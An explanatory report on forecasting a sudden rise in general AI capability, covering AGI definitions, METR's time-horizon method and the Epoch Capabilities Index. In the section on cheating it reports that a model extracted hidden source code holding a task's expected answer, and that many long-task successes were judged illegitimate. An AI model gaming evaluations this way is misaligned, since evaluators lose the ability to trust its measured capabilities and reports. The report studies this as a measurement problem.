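# Could general AI capability jump within months? Measurement, evidence and testable forecasts

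## What would count as a jump to near-universal ability

At the end of 2026, AI systems beat specialists at some cognitive tasks and fail at others that an ordinary office worker handles every day. Some researchers and forecasters expect this gap to close abruptly. They think that within months, AI could do nearly every cognitive task as well as the best human experts. Their main reason is that AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, so better systems could speed up the development of still better ones.

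The claim took its current form in November 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Four days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. It also forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. An SAR is an AI system that a company would prefer, for research, to a team of the world's best human researchers working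 without AI.

These forecasts concern different events. An SAR needs to excel at one kind of work and a TED-AI at nearly all kinds, while superintelligence usually means something well beyond the best humans. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other endpoints people have in mind when they give a date, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

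### Level, acceleration and jump

Even with the endpoint fixed, discussions of a sudden rise conflate three quantities. Level is how much a system can do at a given date, measured as the share of tasks it completes or its position on an index. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate at which the level rises. A jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, measured in months or years of progress at the earlier pace.

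An index of general ability that rises 15 points a year gains 3.75 points a quarter. If it gains 15 points in a single quarter and then returns to its old pace, it ends up 11.25 points above the trend, a jump equal to about nine months of progress. If it instead climbs at a steady 30 points a year, its pace has doubled, but no single quarter stands out.

| Time since the start | Points gained on the earlier trend | Points gained with a jump in the first quarter | Points gained with a steady acceleration |
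|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 18.75 | 15 |
| 9 months | 11.25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 26.25 | 30 |
| 24 months | 30 | 41.25 | 60 |

After nine months, the jump and the acceleration have produced the same level, so an observer who knew only the total could not tell which had happened. The observer could tell from the latest quarter's gain, which would be 3.75 points after a jump and 7.5 points under an acceleration.

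The difference matters a good deal for dates. If near-universal ability lay 60 points above the starting level, the old trend would take four years to reach it. The jump would shorten that by only nine months, while the steady acceleration would halve it to two years. Neither would reach the threshold within months unless it was already close, so forecasts of a very fast rise usually assume that the pace keeps increasing. Cotra's one-year figure depends on compounding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a fast rise usually needs a feedback loop in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the one before.

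An older debate about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, was also about the shape of the curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Paul Christiano argued for a slow one in *Takeoff Speeds*. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano too was predicting very rapid progress very soon.

### What "near-universal" leaves open

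Some claims are only about the level of ability AI has reached. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

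Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on what the definition leaves unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim held under those based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be tested under the economic definitions without data on AI replacing labor. Aguilera Briones traces such splits to unstated choices about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort to consider.

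Near-universal task ability here means matching or beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, cheaply and reliably enough to be useful. Each part of that definition involves a choice that can move the date when AI meets it by years.

A definition of near-universal ability first has to specify the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at certain software tasks that would take a human years or decades. The forecast covers only tasks that need little original thinking and have results that are easy to check, so it does not extend to software work in general, let alone law or management. Wording alone can also change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans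 at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

AI can be compared with average adults, well-educated adults or the best specialists in each field, and the result also depends on how much time the humans get. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that used RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The top AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts with two hours per problem, but half as high with 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the same reversal can occur with any system that makes quick early progress and then stalls.

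Reliability has an effect of similar size. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, GPT-6 can work independently on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, which is still far too low for many jobs, the figure drops to 70 minutes.

The definition should include cost, since a system that matches an expert but costs a hundred times the expert's fee would not replace the expert. Speed can matter as much, because a correct answer that arrives too late may be worthless.

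Near-universal task ability, as defined here, covers only cognitive tasks. The largest exclusion is physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, so a definition that included plumbing and nursing would put the threshold much further away.

### SAR, TED-AI and other published definitions

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, each with a hypothetical test. In the test for TED-AI, the system arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and has three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI more loosely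 as AI that can automate all white-collar work. That is a higher bar, because much white-collar work happens in person and the test exempts 5% of remote jobs.

The test for an SAR has changed. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required AI agents that matched the best human researcher, worked 30 times as fast and numbered 30 times the company's human research staff. The December 2025 version dropped both multiples. An SAR now has to equal a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. The relevant skill is "research taste", the judgment used to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The system must also be able to replace the company's whole coding staff using 5% of its computing power. SAR forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 therefore refer to different systems, and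 the April 2025 milestone was harder to reach.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence to divide ability into ten equally weighted components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. A system that scored 100% would still fall well short of TED-AI, because the standard is one educated person rather than the best specialist in every field. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

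In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose their own ten faculties and do not combine them into a total score. They would give a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues still call for further scrutiny of such a system, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability; the world's best surgeon or number theorist, for example, is unlikely to be included.

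OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (as recounted in 吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). "Most" could mean little more than half, which is far less than "virtually all", so OpenAI could in principle announce AGI by its own definition years before anyone builds a TED-AI.

### Benchmarks and the frontier

Nobody can run the TED-AI test directly, so measurements of capability level rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between models. The frontier is the best score any model has reached up to a given date, so it never falls.

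As models improve, benchmarks become saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a typical case. In 2023 models barely beat random guessing on it, and by late 2025, according to *AI in 2025*, the best scored 90% or more. A saturated test cannot show a jump, because a model slightly better than its predecessor and one vastly better would both score close to 100%.

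The score also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both results are genuine, but comparing the second with an older model's score under the standard setup would mix a gain from the model with a gain from the setup. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its tools, and accept that the intelligence credited to a model will then depend partly on what its developers built around it.

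Any statement about the frontier also has to specify whether it counts unreleased models, because developers use new models internally before the public can and sometimes never release them. OpenAI executives expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. A system could therefore cross the threshold months before outsiders can test it. The delay can also make steady internal progress look like a jump. If a developer improves its models smoothly for a year and releases only the last one, the public frontier jumps on release day.

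### Why the weakest areas decide

Researchers call uneven AI ability "jagged". The word comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how this appears in everyday use, when a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. Average accuracy is little help to a user who cannot tell in advance which question the model will get right.

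The same pattern appears between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. The mathematics score has little room to rise, and raising it would not improve the model's office work.

Most jobs draw on several abilities at once, and strength in one often cannot make up for the lack of another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) accounts for this with "soft-min pooling", a formula in which the weakest ability a task requires has the most influence on the predicted result. The models in that study were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition and weakest in areas such as action planning. Better models scored higher overall, but their profiles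 had much the same shape, so their weak areas had not caught up.

The choice of formula can change a model's overall score. GPT-5's 57% was a plain sum, in which full marks for mathematics offset a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten component scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero overall. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) defines general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and so compares models across a range of such formulas. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own total, noting that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

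However, a zero on a test of human faculties does not necessarily rule out near-universal ability. Developers partly make up for missing memory by letting a model reread long records of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an inefficient workaround that fails on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. A weak area matters only if real tasks require it and no workaround covers it.

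Near-universal ability could arrive suddenly without any jump in an index of average ability. Suppose every job in an economy needs the same ten abilities, and a system is at expert level, scored as 100, in nine of them and at zero in the tenth. It can't do any job completely. If the tenth ability then rises steadily to expert level over six months, the average goes up only from 90 to 100, but the share of jobs the system can do goes from none to all. An index could also jump by a year's worth of progress because of gains in areas that were already strong, without bringing the system any closer to the threshold for near-universal ability.

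## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can run on its own. When AI agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

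### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from RE-Bench, HCAST (a collection of software tasks) and a set of very short tasks. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a task must be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, can count as a single long task.

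METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a type of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. Each task typically has about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

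Next, METR runs the model six times on each task through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constants α and β differ from model to model: a higher α means more success on tasks of every length, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and the left side is zero. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two time horizons:

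50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% time horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, the model would succeed at 64% of tasks that take about 9 hours and 36% of tasks that take about 35 hours.

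The curve describes an average over tasks, and results on individual tasks are less smooth. METR tested GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

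### The measured trend

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the frontier time horizon for public models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

The estimated pace for recent models has since risen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

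Part of that change came from the new tasks. On the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although neither model had changed. But the faster pace since 2023 appears on both suites, so the new tasks do not account for all of it.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values for recent models in METR's data file as of October 2026. By then METR had corrected a statistical error and put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days (104 to 158).

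| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
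| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

虎嗅网 gave figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes for GPT-6, which match METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's file had no entry for GPT-6, so the site probably attached the figures to the wrong model.

A model's rank can depend on the success rate used to define the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%. Across the six models, the 80% time horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% one. METR finds that the two have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed about the same.

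These figures leave out models that companies use only internally. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR judged that internal frontier models probably had 50% time horizons of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for the best public models. It put their 80% time horizons at 3 to 4 hours, compared with about 1.5 hours for public models.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gave the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

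Those figures put the newest public models roughly on the earlier trend, with no sign of a jump. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies inside METR's earlier interval. At that pace, 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview in April would become about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was already out. That is close to a working week of about 40 hours.

### How long the trend would take to reach a month

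The time between two time horizons is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between them. A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour time horizon must double 3.4 times to reach one month. That takes about 355 days if the doubling time is 105 days, which is within the range of recent estimates, and about 102 days if the doubling time is 30 days.

The November figure of 40 hours is closer to a working month, at 2.1 doublings away. At 110 days per doubling, that would take about seven and a half months. Reaching a working month in three months would require a doubling time of about 44 days.

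Reaching a working month at 80% reliability would take longer. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short. At 105 days per doubling, public models would get there in about 20 months, around the end of 2027. Top experts complete projects that last months, and near-universal task ability would require AI to do the same at least this reliably. On the measured trend, AI could complete month-long software tasks at lower reliability within a year or so, but reaching near-universal ability in the next few months would require a sharp break from that trend.

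### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR's method works best for tasks of minutes to a few hours, which the strongest models have already mastered. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The Decoder reported that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

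A shortage of long tasks makes a strong model's time horizon much harder to estimate, because easy tasks provide little information about such a model. The curve for Mythos Preview implies a success rate of about 99% on a four-minute task, so another success at that length hardly changes the estimate. Tasks that the model sometimes fails determine the time horizon, and METR has very few of these for the strongest models.

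As a result, the upper end of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, that is more than 11 months of progress.

Critics argue that such estimates can't separate models released a few months apart, and the table supports them. A 50% time horizon of nine hours lies inside the intervals of all six models, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November to Mythos Preview in April. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because it is very hard to tell capability levels apart in that range.

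Overlapping intervals make comparisons between models look somewhat less reliable than they are. METR's intervals show how far an estimate might move with a new set of tasks. If the current tasks are unusually easy for AI, they are easy for every model, so a comparison of two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either estimate alone. The comparison is useful only if the suite has enough tasks that one model can do and the other can't.

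Whether Mythos Preview looks like a jump also depends on the starting point. It was about three months ahead of the 129-day trend when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, but almost exactly on the trend when measured from Claude Opus 4.6. The series alone is therefore not enough to determine whether it was a jump.

### Cheating and modelling choices

More long tasks would not solve every problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

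| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At 129 days per doubling, the scoring rule alone shifts the estimate by more than a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Cheating also affected earlier results. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours for its report on early 2026, it judged at least 16% of the recorded successes to be illegitimate.

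The human times are another source of error. METR averages the times of successful attempts only and treats the result as exact. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

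ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the time horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted success on unseen tasks better than a METR-style baseline. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

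Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the suite. If 50-hour and 500-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would take a model from one to the other, and the chart would show a tenfold jump. If difficulty rises steeply instead, a large gain in ability could look like a slowdown.

### Software tasks and general ability

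METR does not present the time horizon as a measure of all cognitive work, and it lists several reasons why an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. The people it times are new to each task, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an employee who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that no program can score. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

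Some critics think these limits undermine the chart altogether. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived software tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying a real figure of about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and was not measured by METR. It is more than eight times the longest 80% time horizon in METR's October file. Naam's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating the chart to ordinary work than against METR's measurements.

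METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves differed widely between areas. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The measure hardly works in some areas. For tasks that involve understanding video, for example, the time humans needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon means little there.

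The November update gives some idea of what the original tasks miss. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a program can check, but this is much harder when success is a matter of judgment. The research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in three measures of AI capability, but it notes that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics and that progress may not have sped up elsewhere.

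Even within software, a jump would have to be large to show up on the chart. If the doubling time fell from 129 days to 30 for three months, the time horizon would grow about eightfold instead of 1.6-fold. That difference should be visible if METR has enough long tasks and the models do not cheat too much. A one-off jump worth three months of progress would put a model only 1.6 times above the trend, which is well within the uncertainty for a single model.

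A visible jump would still be hard to interpret. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do, so nobody can read the size of an improvement directly from a chart. A sudden rise in METR's measure would be good evidence that AI had become better at well-specified software tasks, but it would not show that AI had improved at judgment, management or learning on the job.

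## Combining benchmarks into one index and testing for acceleration

METR's time horizon depends on a single suite of mostly software tasks, which the strongest models have nearly saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, common sense and other areas. When models saturate an old benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and still place new models on the same scale as old ones.

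### How the index is built

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. In their formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

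Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Its score approaches 100% as its ability rises above that level and 0% as its ability falls below it. The slope reflects how much the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a modest gain in ability takes a model from failing almost everything to passing almost everything.

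Suppose an older model has an ability of 1 and a newer one has an ability of 3. Both take an easy benchmark and a hard one:

| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (ability 1) | 73% | 2% |
| Newer model (ability 3) | 95% | 50% |

The gap in ability is two units in both columns, but the gap in scores is 22 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 48 on the hard one. Raw scores from different benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how far apart two models are in ability.

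Researchers have only the scores, so they must estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. A computer starts with the same guess for every model and benchmark, then adjusts these values until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They supplied no release dates or information about computing power, so the steady rise of the frontier over time is a result of the fit, not an assumption.

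Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their scores. Suppose the older model has a score only on the easy benchmark and the newer one only on the hard benchmark. A third model scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The easy benchmark puts the third model one unit above the older model, and the hard benchmark puts the newer model one unit above the third, so the newer model is two units above the older one. A real fit must also estimate the slopes, so it needs many such links. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

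The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Most models score close to zero on a new and very hard benchmark, which makes its exact difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Their method also uses one overall score per benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count twice.

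### What a point means

The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore chooses a zero and a unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

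A model at 174 is therefore not 16% more capable than a model at 150. But under the formula, gaining a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. If 10 points take a model from 50% to 80% on some benchmark, its odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1. Another 10 points would raise the odds to 16:1, which is a score of 94%.

Equal increases in ECI score may require very different amounts of research or have very different economic value. Nobody knows which score would correspond to near-universal task ability, so we could not predict when AI would reach it even if we knew the score's growth rate precisely.

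ECI scores are easier to interpret when converted to time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their ability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62%. The line implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. A pace of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling time of just under four months, close to METR's own estimates. But the fit included only models with time horizons of a few hours at most, so it is weak support for converting the scores of the newest models, as in the 26.7-hour figure that Naam compared with real work.

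A single number also hides differences between models. The formula accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, so one general factor explains much of the difference between models. Specialization explains part of the rest. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

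Frontier models still have different strengths. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but 3 points ahead in software engineering.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to build its own index, the AECI. Two online summaries, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe how it differs from the public index. The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on the AECI does not correspond to the same score on the ECI.

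Unlike the public index, the AECI can include models that Anthropic has not released. To test for acceleration, Anthropic divides the slope for recent models by the slope for earlier ones. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled, whatever units the index uses, so slope ratios are easier to compare between the two indices than scores.

As with other such indices, a new model's AECI score is very uncertain if most benchmarks are too easy for it, even when the company has hundreds of benchmarks. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation because they don't have the internal benchmarks.

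### How soon an acceleration would show up

Ho and colleagues used a simulation to test how quickly one could detect an acceleration with an index of this kind. They generated artificial scores, assuming that ability rises steadily until a certain date and then at least twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rises at a constant rate. They estimated the abilities from those scores alone, as they would with real data, and fitted two joined lines to the frontier. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

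The method detected a doubled pace within two to three months when the scores were moderately noisy and all models were on the faster path. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. A four- or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

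Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The case with slower detection is more relevant to claims of a recent acceleration in AI research, because those claims concern one or two leading companies.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that the pace of progress had just doubled, and the method then detected a doubling, that chance would rise only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

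### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied the same procedure to real scores, they found a break in April 2024. The frontier's pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the twofold threshold they had set, so their method would not have flagged the clearest acceleration in the record.

Epoch AI studied the same change on the ECI scale, with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a new record, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

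A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI corrected for this with two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, by a factor of 13.5 on the first and 5.7 on the second. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line scored better in 90% of them on the first criterion and in about 80% on the second.

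The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The whole interval for the date of the bend on the ECI lies before that month, so the bend seems to have come too early for reasoning models to have caused the acceleration.

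The mismatch probably arose because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet at the bend, which ruled out a one-off jump. If the frontier jumps and then advances faster, two joined lines can fit the data only by bending before the jump. Epoch AI's next study allowed for a jump.

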